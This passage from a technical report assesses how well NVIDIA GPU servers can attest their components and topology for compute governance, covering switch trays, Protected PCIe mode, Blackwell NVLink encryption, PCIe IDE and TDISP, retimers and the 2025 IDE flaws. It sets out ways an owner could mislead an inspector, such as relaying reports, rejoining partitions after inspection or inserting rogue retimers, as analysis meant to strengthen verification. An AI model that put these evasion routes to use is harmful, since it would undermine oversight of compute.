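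An external root's presence in the inventory also doesn't prove that a verifier can use it. NVIDIA's SPDM list includes external roots in general, so the 17 in the DGX H100 can probably sign. The evidence is more direct for the GPUs and NVSwitches. *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announces a program that collects signed evidence from H100 and Blackwell GPUs and from the LS10, the NVSwitch chip of the H100 generation. The program runs on the host and sends the evidence to NVIDIA's remote attestation service for checking. This route bypasses the BMC, but the verifier then has to trust the host software to collect the evidence.

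### The GB200 and GB300 compute trays

A GPU without an external root of trust may still be able to attest. Every GPU in the DGX H100 inventory has an external root, but none of the four Blackwell GPUs does in the GB200 compute tray inventory that NVIDIA published in October 2025. The go-nvtrust announcement shows that Blackwell GPUs produce signed evidence, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises device attestation for its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. The most likely explanation is that the root of trust moved into the GPU.

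The GB200 inventory has six external roots: one for the BMC, one for the HMC, two for the CPUs and two for the FPGAs. Five CPLDs have version numbers but no root. The same is true of an entry called HGX_PCIeSwitchConfig_0, which appears to hold the configuration of a PCIe switch. That configuration is directly relevant to composition, but the only evidence of it in the inventory is an eight-digit version number.

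NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL Update Examples* lists a similar inventory for the next model, with package files from April 2025. It shows five external roots because it includes only one FPGA. The five CPLDs and the PCIe switch configuration again have none. The inventory adds four microcontrollers on the GPU modules and two parts labelled SMA, also without external roots. Whether any of these parts has an internal root is as uncertain as it is for the DGX parts, although a simple microcontroller seems less likely to have one than a GPU.

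Neither inventory lists a retimer. The trays may have none, or they may have retimers whose firmware this tool doesn't update. An inspector would have to open a tray or see its board design to find out.

The values the external roots sign may also differ from those on the switch tray. NVIDIA's list of 64 values applies to switch trays whose roots run firmware 01.04.0009 or later, but the GB200 and GB300 compute tray samples both show 01.04.0008. NVIDIA warns verifiers that the numbering can change with root firmware updates, so only the reference file for the exact release is a safe guide.

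Outside the trays, NVIDIA's package list for both racks includes files for the power supplies and the power shelf controllers. This shows that their firmware can be updated, but not whether they can sign evidence.

### Network adapters and the Vera Rubin generation

NVIDIA's network adapters attest themselves, and the company's networking attestation document has covered more of them with each release. NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* (2023) dates the first release to August 2023. Revisions added the BlueField-3 in January 2025 and the ConnectX-8 in March 2025. Version 6.0, which followed the March 2026 edition, also covers the ConnectX-9. These adapters use internal roots of trust. On a BlueField card, for example, the verifier addresses a Redfish target named HGX_IRoT_NIC_0 and can request particular measurements or all of them.

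The ConnectX reports contain more than a hash of the firmware image. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* also lists a hash of the firmware configuration set by the server maker, which can expose a card with genuine firmware but altered settings. NVIDIA publishes reference files for the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 on a public service, according to its *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*. The files follow a draft of the CoRIM standard, so their format may change when the standard becomes final.

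NVIDIA treats the switch chip in Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, similarly. *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists two firmware hashes, four hashes of firmware configuration and a hash of hardware configuration, all with reference values. On the GB200 tray, by contrast, a neighbouring chip signs for the NVSwitch and mostly covers the stored firmware. The new configuration hashes may or may not cover which port leads where. The NVLink6 chip also signs a hash of "instance-based" hardware configuration. NVIDIA gives no reference value for this hash, presumably because it differs between chips, but an inspector could record it on a first visit and check for changes later.

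The NVLink6 chip is missing from the list of devices whose CoRIM files are on NVIDIA's public service, even though the chip's table marks most values as part of a CoRIM. Its files may come with the switch firmware instead, as they do for the GB200 switch tray.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia ramps up production of Vera Rubin* (2026) reported in June that volume production of Vera Rubin racks was starting and that NVIDIA expected to ship the first complete systems in the fall. The platform uses the BlueField-4, which NVIDIA's SPDM list does not yet include. The tray's BMCs, CPLDs and power parts can't be graded until there is a tray inventory to compare with a list of attesters.

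In the summary of a June 2026 talk on attesting Vera Rubin, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) list binding a rack's separate components into one trusted system, to prevent relay and substitution, among the remaining challenges.

Switches outside the NVLink network may support fewer attestation methods. NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2026), from the March 2026 manual for NVLink switches, has sections on both SPDM and TPM attestation. The corresponding manual for InfiniBand switches, which connect servers across a cluster, has a section only on the TPM. These switches might still support SPDM attestation, but an inspector planning to rely on it would need to confirm this with NVIDIA.

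### The parts by platform and grade

In the table below, "at least 2" means that an inventory names the part, but it is unclear from the documents whether the part has an internal root of trust or rejects unsigned firmware. "Probably 4" means that the inventory shows an external root of trust, but no list confirms that this root responds to a verifier on that platform.

| Part | Platform | Grade | What the evidence covers | Source and date |
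|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC, CPU firmware, FPGA, both NVSwitches | GB200 switch tray | 4 | Stored and booted firmware, fuses, debug tokens | NVIDIA, undated; reference files NVIDIA, March 2026 |
| UEFI firmware and Secure Boot policy | GB200 switch tray | 4 | TPM registers 0 and 7 | NVIDIA, undated |
| NVOS bootloaders | GB200 switch tray | Signed, but short of 4 | TPM register 4, with no reference value | NVIDIA, undated |
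| CPLDs | GB200 switch tray | At least 2 | One entry, no meaningful version | NVIDIA, undated |
| GPUs, NVSwitches | DGX H100 | 4 | Signed evidence collected by host software | *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing*, undated |
| Host BMC, BIOS, HMC, GPU-tray FPGA and PCIe switch | DGX H100 | Probably 4 | Firmware, through external roots | NVIDIA, packages from 2023 |
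| CPLDs, power supplies, motherboard PCIe switches, retimers | DGX H100 and H200 | At least 2 | Version numbers | NVIDIA, 2026 |
| CPLDs, power supplies, Broadcom PCIe switches | DGX B200 and B300 | At least 2 | Version numbers | NVIDIA and NVIDIA, 2026 |
| BMC, HMC, CPUs, FPGAs | GB200 and GB300 compute trays | Probably 4 | Firmware, through external roots | NVIDIA, October 2025; NVIDIA, packages from April 2025 |
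| CPLDs, PCIe switch configuration | GB200 and GB300 compute trays | At least 2 | Version numbers | NVIDIA, October 2025; NVIDIA, packages from April 2025 |
| GPU-module microcontrollers, SMA parts | GB300 compute tray | At least 2 | Version numbers | NVIDIA, packages from April 2025 |
| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9, BlueField-3 | Various servers | 4 | Firmware; on the ConnectX-8 also firmware configuration | NVIDIA and NVIDIA, undated |
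| NVLink6 switch chip | Vera Rubin | 4, if the verifier can get the reference file | Firmware, firmware configuration, hardware configuration | NVIDIA, undated |

The parts that stay at "at least 2" mostly power, reset and connect the other parts. A customer worried about stolen data may accept this because the GPUs and CPUs that handle the data can sign evidence, but a regulator concerned with composition has more reason to object.

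### Caliptra, OpenPRoT and other makers' accelerators

Caliptra could raise several of these grades if chip makers built it into parts that now lack a root of trust. OpenPRoT is a related open-source project for root-of-trust firmware. The NVIDIA inventories do not show whether either is already in use. They name each root by what it protects, as in HGX_FW_ERoT_CPU_0, and give a firmware version, but do not identify the design inside. NVIDIA is a founder of the Caliptra project, but this does not establish that its products use Caliptra, since a company can support a design years before shipping it. The maker of a given BMC, switch or adapter would have to confirm whether that exact model uses either one.

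The grades above apply only to NVIDIA platforms, not to servers built around AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. Those servers have their own BMCs, programmable logic and links between accelerators, so each would need the same comparison of inventory and attesters. A part from the same supplier could still get a different grade, because the server maker decides whether to place an external root beside it.

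## How far switch and network adapter evidence covers the topology

A firmware hash identifies the program running on a switch but not the settings it uses. The same approved firmware can connect eight GPUs as one group or keep them in two groups of four. In a GPU server, data paths depend on the routing tables and partitions of the NVSwitches, the port settings of the PCIe switches, and the configuration of the network adapters. To rely on any of these settings, a verifier needs the chip to sign it or must trust the software that wrote it.

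### NVLink routing and partitions

NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software sets up the NVSwitches' routing and divides the GPUs into partitions, which are groups that can exchange data over NVLink. The wiring limits what Fabric Manager can do. On eight-GPU boards of the H100 generation, each GPU has eighteen links, four to each of two NVSwitches and five to each of the other two. The B200 and B300 boards have only two NVSwitches, with nine links from each GPU to each switch. NVIDIA does not support joining two boards over NVLink in either generation. This makes the board a convenient unit for an inspector, although a determined owner might still be able to join two without NVIDIA's support.

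Partitions matter more in a rack like the GB200 NVL72, where 72 GPUs share one set of switches. NVIDIA describes two partition modes in the release notes for its 580 driver series. In the default mode, a GPU needs a reset when it moves to another partition, but in Trusted NVLink Partition Mode it apparently doesn't. In both modes, software can change which GPUs are joined without anyone touching a cable. The same driver series keeps the GPUs running at reduced bandwidth if one switch tray fails or is removed, so a working rack isn't proof that all its switches are present.

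The signed evidence from the GB200 switch tray doesn't appear to cover these settings. NVIDIA lists only firmware, bootloaders and some UEFI settings for the tray, not routing tables or partitions. Administrators change the switch's settings through NVUE once NVOS is running.

A rack with all 72 GPUs in one partition should therefore produce the same hashes as a rack with two partitions of 36. An owner could declare two partitions of 36 and later join them with only administrator access to the fabric software. To prevent this, the switch could hash its active routing table and sign the result on request. Or the tray could measure the fabric software and its configuration as well as the bootloaders.

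### Protected PCIe mode on the H100 and H200

NVIDIA attests a whole group of connected chips in Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. The mode protects a cloud customer's data from the cloud company. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the company cannot read it. The host assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches to that one virtual machine.

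In NVIDIA's ordinary confidential mode, NVLink and the NVSwitches are outside the trust boundary, so a GPU's copy engine has to encrypt data before it crosses a link, which slows some work down. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier* explains that the newer mode treats the links as trusted and sends data over them unencrypted. Data between the CPU and the GPUs stays encrypted. Because the switches are trusted in this mode, they have to be checked. NVIDIA's general availability announcement listed switch attestation and the removal of NVLink encryption as changes in the same release.

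A respondent on NVIDIA's developer forum confirmed in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* that the removal leaves data on the links open to a physical attack. The respondent added that equipment that can decode NVLink may be hard to obtain, that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that the modification might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles would do less to stop an owner who has sole access to the machine for months.

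In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) restricts the mode to air-cooled boards with exactly eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. The GPUs can exchange data directly over NVLink but not over PCIe. GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network adapter read GPU memory without going through the CPU's memory, is incompatible with both this mode and the single-GPU mode. These restrictions might help a regulator by closing some of the fast paths out of the group, but only while the mode is on. The owner can restart the server in another mode after the inspection.

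NVIDIA's *Architecture* sets out sixteen steps for verifying such a server, which come down to the following:

1. The verifier tool counts the GPUs and NVSwitches.
2. It checks that each one is configured for confidential computing.
3. It collects a signed report from every GPU, or loads the reports from a file.
4. NVIDIA's software checks the reports, either on the same machine or through NVIDIA's remote service.
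5. If the GPUs pass, the tool does the same for the NVSwitches.
6. It runs a topology check.
7. It marks the GPUs as ready for work and prints the result of each stage.

The ready mark is weak evidence by itself because users can also set it by hand. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a sample run in which the tool finds eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, uses one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, and reports that the topology check succeeded.

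### What the topology check reads

NVIDIA says the check ensures that the devices are "securely connected in the expected configuration", but does not say what it compares. If the tool only counted devices, eight genuine GPUs and four genuine NVSwitches would pass even if they came from two different servers. A stronger check would compare the neighbours each device reports.

The data for the stronger check exists in the list of claims, or individual statements about the device, that NVIDIA's software produces after checking a report. In version 3.0 of this format, NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* includes an interface ID for the switch itself and a list of IDs for its connections to GPUs. *GPU Claims* includes a corresponding list for each GPU's connections to NVSwitches. All three fields are optional.

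On an intact board, each of the eight GPUs should list the same four switches, and each switch should list the same eight GPUs. A verifier could match the 32 entries from the GPUs against the switches' own IDs. Matching the switches' entries to the GPUs is harder, because the claims have no matching interface ID for the GPU itself. The GPU's general device ID might work, if it uses the same values. Even without it, the verifier could check that all four switches list the same eight IDs.

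This would improve on twelve separate reports. If the owner relayed one GPU's report from another server, it would list that server's switches and wouldn't match the other reports. To avoid this mismatch, the owner would have to relay all twelve reports from a second complete board. A ninth GPU attached to an NVSwitch should also appear as a ninth entry in that switch's list. The devices would then come close to the fifth grade, signed measurements tied to a place in the machine.

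Whether they reach it depends partly on where the IDs come from. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the GPU's signed report as measurements plus an opaque block of metadata. That block is the most likely source of the IDs. If the driver supplied them separately, whoever controlled the driver could change them.

If a switch identifies itself to a GPU just by announcing its ID over an unencrypted link, an undeclared device could announce the same ID. Authentication between neighbouring devices would make this much harder, but NVIDIA does not mention any in its claims.

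The lists may also not record each link separately. NVIDIA calls the entries "unique", which suggests that each neighbour appears once, however many links lead to it. The board has 144 links but only 32 GPU-switch pairs, so someone might be able to disconnect or divert a single link without changing either list.

The documents don't make clear how the tool uses these IDs. Version 1 produces the older 2.0 claims by default, which have no neighbour IDs, yet it also reports a topology check. Either it reads the IDs directly from the reports or its check is weaker. NVIDIA publishes the code under an open licence, so an inspector can read it to find out which, and write a stricter check if necessary.

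Version 2, which NVIDIA recommends in its *Introduction* to the tool, suits an outside verifier better. According to NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide*, it accepts evidence files, a nonce and a policy file from the user. A regulator could send the owner a nonce, receive the files and check them on its own computer. The regulator could also set a policy that rejects any report without the optional neighbour IDs. It would still see only the reports that the owner chose to send, which is why the switches' lists of neighbours are useful.

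Neither set of claims includes routing tables or partitions. This matters less in Protected PCIe mode, where one virtual machine has all the devices. The verifier tool requires Fabric Manager, which probably runs inside that virtual machine. If so, a regulator that knew the virtual machine's exact contents could infer the fabric settings from the processor's signed measurement of the virtual machine. This would work only if the measurement covered Fabric Manager's configuration and nobody could change that configuration after launch.

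### Blackwell's encrypted NVLink

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware for NVLink, so they don't have to send data through the copy engine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs share one confidential virtual machine and encrypt the traffic between them. NVIDIA's driver release of the same month still allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that encryption was working on eight-GPU B200 systems with the 590 driver. NVIDIA also lists the B300 as supporting it.

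| | Single-GPU mode | Protected PCIe | Blackwell multi-GPU mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU generation | Hopper and Blackwell | Hopper | Blackwell |
| GPUs per virtual machine | 1 | 8, with 4 NVSwitches | Up to 8 |
| NVLink traffic | None between GPUs | Plain text | Encrypted in hardware |
| NVSwitch attestation | Not described | Part of the procedure | Not described |

The encryption slows running models slightly and training them more. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with confidential mode on and off on a single server with eight B200s. With well-configured software, running a large model lost about 1.5% of throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%, which they attribute entirely to encrypted communication between the GPUs. They measured only performance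 and assumed the mode was secure. If larger systems behave like this one, a rule that required NVLink encryption might therefore reduce a developer's training speed by about a tenth.

The change from Hopper to Blackwell has a drawback for a verifier interested in composition. A device without the keys can't read Blackwell's NVLink traffic or insert its own, but the attestation that Asad and Grunseid describe consists of one signed report from the processor and one from the GPU, with none from the switch. In its prerequisites for switch attestation, NVIDIA lists the LS10, the Hopper-generation switch chip, in Protected PCIe mode.

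Leaving the switches out of attestation makes sense for a customer worried about stolen data, because they carry only encrypted traffic. But a regulator loses the switches' lists of connected GPUs. It might still get half of the topology if Blackwell GPUs fill in the optional list of switches they connect to. The best evidence would combine Blackwell's encryption with Hopper's switch reports.

Encryption also doesn't restrain the party that controls the virtual machine. In a governed system this may be the owner, who could run the GPUs with confidential mode off, so the regulator would need regular signed evidence that the mode was on. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats the mode addresses, but a regulator has to consider an owner with unlimited access to the hardware.

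### Network adapters and the NVLink 6 switch chip

NVIDIA says its ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 adapters, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch chip all attest through SPDM 1.1. On the BlueField-3, an internal root of trust holds measurements of the card's Arm processor and network components, and an external root of trust covers the card's BMC.

These measurements identify the software that the card started with. A BlueField card's software can change the rules for forwarding traffic while it runs, and firmware measurements wouldn't necessarily reveal those rules. Even the ConnectX-8's signed configuration hash doesn't show where the card's cable leads. To show that, an adapter would have to sign the identity of the device at the far end of its cable, much as the NVSwitch claims identify GPUs.

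SPDM lets a device hold several certificate chains in numbered slots, and a server maker could use a spare slot to certify that a card belongs in a particular machine. But the BlueField interface supports only slot 0, which contains NVIDIA's own chain, so a regulator would have to record the pairing elsewhere, for example in a platform certificate.

The NVLink 6 chip's configuration hashes look more promising for topology, but most of them probably can't cover partitions. NVIDIA publishes reference values for them, so they should be the same on every correctly configured chip running a given release. Partitions vary between customers, so a hash that included them would not match a single published value. The "instance-based" hash of hardware configuration has no reference value, so it could include partitions, but its name suggests that it covers fixed properties of the individual chip rather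 than routing. An inspector with access to a Vera Rubin rack could test this by moving a GPU to another partition and checking whether any signed value changed.

### PCIe switches

PCIe gives the GPUs a second, slower path to each other. The switch's port configuration and a group of settings called Access Control Services (ACS) determine whether two devices below the switch may exchange data directly or must send it up towards the CPU, where the host can check it.

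Host software can change the ACS settings while the server runs. NVIDIA's documentation for sharing GPUs among virtual machines includes a script that writes a new value to the ACS register of each device that has one, then reads it back to confirm the change. The script needs administrator access to the host but doesn't alter any firmware, so a signed hash of the switch's firmware would be the same before and after. To detect the change, a verifier would need signed readings of the register, taken often enough to catch a temporary change.

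Operators usually use ordinary software to learn which devices share a PCIe switch. NVIDIA's *Validate PCI Switch System Topology* recommends using the program lstopo to confirm that a GPU and a network adapter are under the same switch, which is required for fast storage access. The program draws a map from what the operating system has found. This is enough for an owner who wants good performance, but one who wanted to mislead an inspector could alter the operating system or the map.

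There is little signed evidence about these switches. In the DGX H100, only the switch on the GPU tray has a listed external root of trust, and NVIDIA's documents show no signed report from a Broadcom switch or an Astera Labs retimer. Those chips and Microchip's PCIe switches may be unable to sign reports, or they may be able to sign them but the server may not collect them.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A chip that cannot sign needs to be replaced or paired with an external root of trust. For a chip that can sign, new BMC firmware and published reference values might be enough. In both cases, the signed measurements would also have to include the port and ACS settings to provide any evidence of topology.

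Confidential computing gives server makers little reason to add attestation to PCIe switches. Nertney and Mandakolathur ask only that a switch between the CPU and GPU be able to pass encrypted IDE packets through, so that both ends can protect their data without trusting the switch.

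## What the PCIe standards protect when a retimer sits on the link

Encryption between the two ends of a PCIe path guards against untrustworthy retimers and switches. The IDE standard encrypts and authenticates packets, and the TDISP standard governs how a confidential virtual machine accepts a device. Both are optional, and a server can contain hardware for them without using it. They would suit the DGX H100, whose ten retimers have no listed root of trust, but its GPUs protect their PCIe traffic differently.

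### How a retimer works

A fast electrical signal weakens and blurs as it crosses a circuit board. PCIe 5.0 runs at up to 32 gigabits per second per lane in each direction, according to Astera Labs slides on deciding when a link needs a retimer, so a sixteen-lane link carries about 64 gigabytes per second each way. At that speed, the signal may be too degraded to read by the time it gets from a CPU to a GPU on another tray. A retimer recovers the bits and retransmits them with a clean clock, whereas an amplifier would boost the noise along with the signal.

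A retimer has to take part in link training, the negotiation in which two ports agree on a speed and width and tune their transmitters. It relays the training messages, changes some of them, and tunes the signal separately for the stretch of wire on each side. After training, every packet passes through it. PCIe scrambles the bits to improve the signal, but the formula is public, so scrambling hides nothing from the retimer.

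A retimer doesn't appear to software as a device. A GPU or switch has an address and a set of configuration registers, so the operating system finds it when scanning the PCIe bus. A retimer has no such address, so it is missing from a map drawn with lstopo. A port can record that a retimer signaled its presence during link training, but a chip designed to stay hidden could omit that signal.

The damage that altered retimer firmware could do depends on the chip. If fixed circuits forward the data and firmware only adjusts signal settings, altered firmware could degrade or cut the link but not rewrite packets. An owner who replaced the retimer with a different chip wouldn't face that limit. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, counts "rogue" retimers among the threats that IDE addresses, and expects attackers to use them to try to read, insert, delete, reorder or modify packets.

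### Retimer firmware on the DGX H100

Operators update the two retimers on the DGX H100's motherboard tray one at a time. Under NVIDIA's procedure, the operator logs in to the BMC over the network, names the retimer as the target and sends a firmware package to the BMC's Redfish update service. The update takes nine seconds in NVIDIA's sample run, and the new firmware takes effect only after separate activation steps.

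Anyone with an administrator account on the BMC can at least try to change the retimer's firmware. NVIDIA's instructions don't specify whether either the BMC or the retimer would reject an unsigned image.

The PCIe standards also don't cover how the retimer loads its firmware at power-on. Retimers commonly read it from a small memory chip beside them. If the DGX H100 uses this arrangement, someone with the case open could replace the contents of that chip without involving the BMC. The management bus that configures the retimer may offer another way in. In either case, the BMC's inventory would list a firmware version that the retimer isn't running. A retimer that checked a signature every time it loaded its firmware would prevent this, and one that also signed a measurement of the firmware would let an outside verifier confirm which version is running.

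### How IDE protects a packet

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, explains in *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) that IDE sits between PCIe's transaction layer and its data link layer. The transaction layer forms the packets, and the data link layer delivers them reliably across one link. A retimer works below both layers, on the physical signal, so the packets are already encrypted when they reach it.

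Intel's TDX Connect, for example, lets confidential virtual machines use PCIe devices directly. In its architecture specification, Intel (2025) assigns the setup to the TDX module, a small trusted program on the CPU. The host's ordinary software passes messages between this module and the device but can't read the encrypted ones. The steps below describe the setup and the traffic that follows.

1. The TDX module and the device agree on an SPDM version and a set of algorithms.
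2. The module fetches the device's certificate chain.
3. They exchange keys, open an encrypted SPDM session, and the module collects the device's signed measurements.
4. The module sends IDE keys to the device through this session and programs matching keys into the root port, where the PCIe path leaves the CPU.
5. The sending port encrypts the data in each packet with AES-GCM, a cipher that also produces an authentication tag.
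6. The receiving port recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ.

The encryption takes four inputs:

(encrypted data, tag) = AES-GCM(key, counter, header, data)

The header contains the packet's type and address. It normally stays readable because switches need the address to route the packet. The tag still covers the header, so a retimer that changed the address would cause the check to fail.

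Each port keeps its own copy of the counter and advances it as packets pass. If a retimer drops, repeats or swaps packets, the two copies no longer match and the check fails. A single counter isn't enough for all traffic because PCIe lets some packets overtake others to avoid deadlock. IDE therefore keeps a separate counter for each of PCIe's three packet classes (writes, requests that need a reply, and the replies) and has to check overtaking between classes by other means.

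A new encrypted session can still rely on old device measurements, because by default the host may store the measurements that the device signed when it first connected and pass them to each virtual machine later. Intel also describes a dynamic option, in which the virtual machine supplies a nonce and the device signs a fresh set of measurements. A regulator would want to use this option with its own nonce. The device signs the whole exchange, so a remote verifier can check it, and firmware elsewhere in the device can't forge the measurements merely by managing the session.

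### Link IDE and selective IDE

Link IDE protects traffic between neighbouring ports. If a switch lies between the CPU and the GPU, it decrypts each packet on arrival and encrypts it again for the next link, so both ends have to trust the switch with the data. Selective IDE protects traffic from one end of the path to the other, so switches forward the packets without being able to decrypt them.

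Intel uses selective IDE in TDX Connect to keep switches outside the trust boundary. AMD (2023) does the same in SEV-TIO, its equivalent technology. Only the root port and the device hold the keys, so a switch or a physical attacker on the path can't decrypt the data or alter it without detection. A retimer has no keys under either form of IDE because it isn't a port.

Selective IDE is the better choice for a customer protecting data, but an inspector could learn more about a server's composition from link IDE. Under link IDE, each port would share keys with its immediate neighbour, which suits a map of the server built from components' signed statements about their neighbours. Selective IDE can show that a CPU and a GPU share keys, but not how many switches lie between them. Link IDE would only help if the switches could identify themselves, and the DGX H100's two motherboard switches may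 be unable to do so.

Selective IDE also covers only chosen streams of traffic, so an undeclared GPU could still send unencrypted packets over the same wires.

### What TDISP locks

Encryption doesn't help a virtual machine if the host has configured the device to send data to the wrong place. TDISP lets the virtual machine inspect the configuration and prevents the host from changing it afterwards without detection. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes it as an optional extension that had been in development for almost two years.

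TDISP applies to a device interface, meaning the part of a device that a host assigns to one virtual machine. It may be a whole GPU or a share of a network card. Each interface is always in one of four states:

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Unlocked | The host configures the interface, which should hold no confidential data yet |
| Locked | The configuration is frozen, and the virtual machine inspects it |
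| Run | The virtual machine has accepted the interface, which can now read and write its private memory |
| Error | The device has detected a change or a security failure, and must not expose confidential data |

AMD gives the base address registers as an example of what the lock freezes. These registers determine where a device's memory and controls appear in the computer's address space. Without a lock, a hostile host could present a harmless configuration, wait for the virtual machine to approve it, and then change the addresses. Once the interface is locked, changing the addresses moves it to the error state. Cadence also lists an incorrect nonce and an insecure IDE state as error conditions. The nonce probably prevents the host from using an old approval to start an interface that it has since reconfigured.

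Once the interface is running, the device sets a special bit in its memory requests. The CPU lets a request into the virtual machine's private memory only if this bit is set and the request arrived through IDE.

The lock covers one interface on one device. It doesn't freeze a retimer's firmware or a switch's port settings. Intel adds some protection at the CPU's end by restricting the host's control over the root port, including its ACS settings, but the ACS settings of switches further down the path remain a gap.

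In Intel's design, the host can also detach any interface from a virtual machine and shut down the encrypted connection at any time. The customer's data stays protected because the device loses access to it. But an owner could stop using the protected configuration after an inspection, as with NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode.

### What IDE protects and what it leaves open

| IDE protects | IDE leaves open |
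|---|---|
| The data in packets, which a retimer sees only in encrypted form | The number, size and timing of packets, and usually their addresses |
| Integrity, because the receiver rejects altered or inserted packets | Availability, because a retimer can slow the link or cut it |
| Order, because the receiver detects missing, repeated or rearranged packets, apart from the flaws described below | Location, because the keys identify the device at the other end but not where it is |

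A retimer can slow a link by making it train at a lower speed or with fewer lanes. The operator may attribute the slowdown to a poor connector. Traffic volume is visible without the encryption keys, so an inspector could use a meter on the link to measure how much data crosses it.

The largest gap for composition is that SPDM and IDE do not verify where a device is. Suppose an owner replaces a retimer with a device that carries the encrypted packets over a longer cable to a GPU in another chassis. SPDM would still authenticate the GPU and IDE would work normally, yet the claim that the GPU is inside the server would be false. The owner would need physical access and equipment that can keep up with the link, but companies already sell products that extend PCIe between chassis.

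PCIe's time limits wouldn't reliably expose such a device. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the standard, recommends that a port normally wait at least 10 milliseconds for a reply. In that time, light in an optical fibre could reach a device 1,000 km away and return. Performance would suffer even at much shorter distances, but an owner might accept that. An inspector would have to trace the cabling or measure response times far more precisely to rule out such a device.

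### The flaws disclosed in December 2025

On 9 December 2025, PCI-SIG and CERT/CC disclosed three flaws that four Intel employees had found in the IDE specification. A manufacturer could therefore follow the specification correctly and still build a vulnerable product. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) describes most clearly what each flaw allows.

| Flaw | Weakness in the specification | Effect |
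|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | Insufficient rules on packet order | An attacker can replay or reorder encrypted packets without detection |
| CVE-2025-9613 | Insufficient rules on reusing a request's identifying tag after the request times out | A reply can reach the wrong security context, such as another virtual machine |
| CVE-2025-9614 | Insufficient rules on clearing out old packets when a device changes keys or owner | A delayed write from the previous user can take effect in the next user's context |

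CVE-2025-9612 is the most relevant to retimers because they are well placed to reorder packets. Reordering can do harm even if the attacker can't read the data. In one of Cadence's general examples of link attacks, swapping a read and a write to the same location gives the reader an out-of-date value.

PCI-SIG has drafted a correction called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" (TLP is the standard's term for a packet). PCIe versions 6.5 and 7.1 will include it, and manufacturers can also apply it to existing PCIe 5 systems. CERT/CC also tells manufacturers to follow an erratum to PCIe 6.0, and tells users to install firmware updates. It warns that operating systems may not detect an attack, because IDE works below them.

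In its security advisory, Intel (2025) lists Xeon 6 processors with performance cores as affected and gives guidance on each flaw. For CVE-2025-9614, it also recommends moving to the first production release of TDX Connect. AMD believed its EPYC 9005 processors might be affected, but on the day of disclosure it listed no patch and was waiting for more details from PCI-SIG.

All three flaws have low severity scores, at 3.0 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 1.8 on the next. Exploiting them requires a complex attack and privileged or physical access. PCI-SIG nevertheless warned, in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that an attacker could breach the isolation between confidential environments. The low scores are less reassuring for a governed system, because its owner already has the necessary access. None of the flaws, as described, appears to let a device forge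 its identity, so they threaten the data on a link more than a verifier's count of GPUs.

CERT/CC lists NVIDIA as not affected and gives no reason. NVIDIA's products might handle these cases correctly, or they might not have used IDE. CERT/CC listed the status of 19 of the 25 organisations as unknown, including several large cloud companies.

### How Hopper GPUs protect PCIe traffic without IDE

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, researchers from IBM and Ohio State University examined how an H100 protects its traffic in confidential mode. They modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to log its exchanges with the GPU and inspected the memory the two share.

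The driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and opens an SPDM session with the GPU. The two sides derive 44 keys from the resulting secret, for different kinds of traffic. To send data, software encrypts it in the virtual machine's private memory and copies the result to a staging buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Data from the GPU follows the same route in reverse, and counters prevent an attacker from replaying old messages. The data passing through a retimer is encrypted here too, although the PCIe ports themselves encrypt nothing.

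IDE protects the data in every packet of a stream, whichever program sent it. On Hopper, each kind of communication needs its own protection in software, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that some have gaps:

- The driver encrypts the contents of commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves their headers and queue pointers readable. An attacker who changed the pointers might repeat, skip or reorder commands.
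- Data transfers through that processor are encrypted, but large ones take longer, so their timing can reveal their size. The researchers logged 4,394 such transfers.
- Reports of memory faults are encrypted, with only a position pointer exposed. The researchers considered the risk low.
- The channel that sets up shared CPU and GPU memory leaves its queue and completion signals unprotected. The commands have signatures, so the GPU should still reject altered ones.
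- Commands to erase GPU memory have signatures but no encryption, and an attacker could tamper with the signals that report completion.
- Transfers by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, remain largely unknown because that software is closed. The researchers saw it collect encryption keys and inferred that it encrypts the users' data.

The CUDA transfers include training data and model weights, so the evidence is weakest for the traffic that customers probably care about most.

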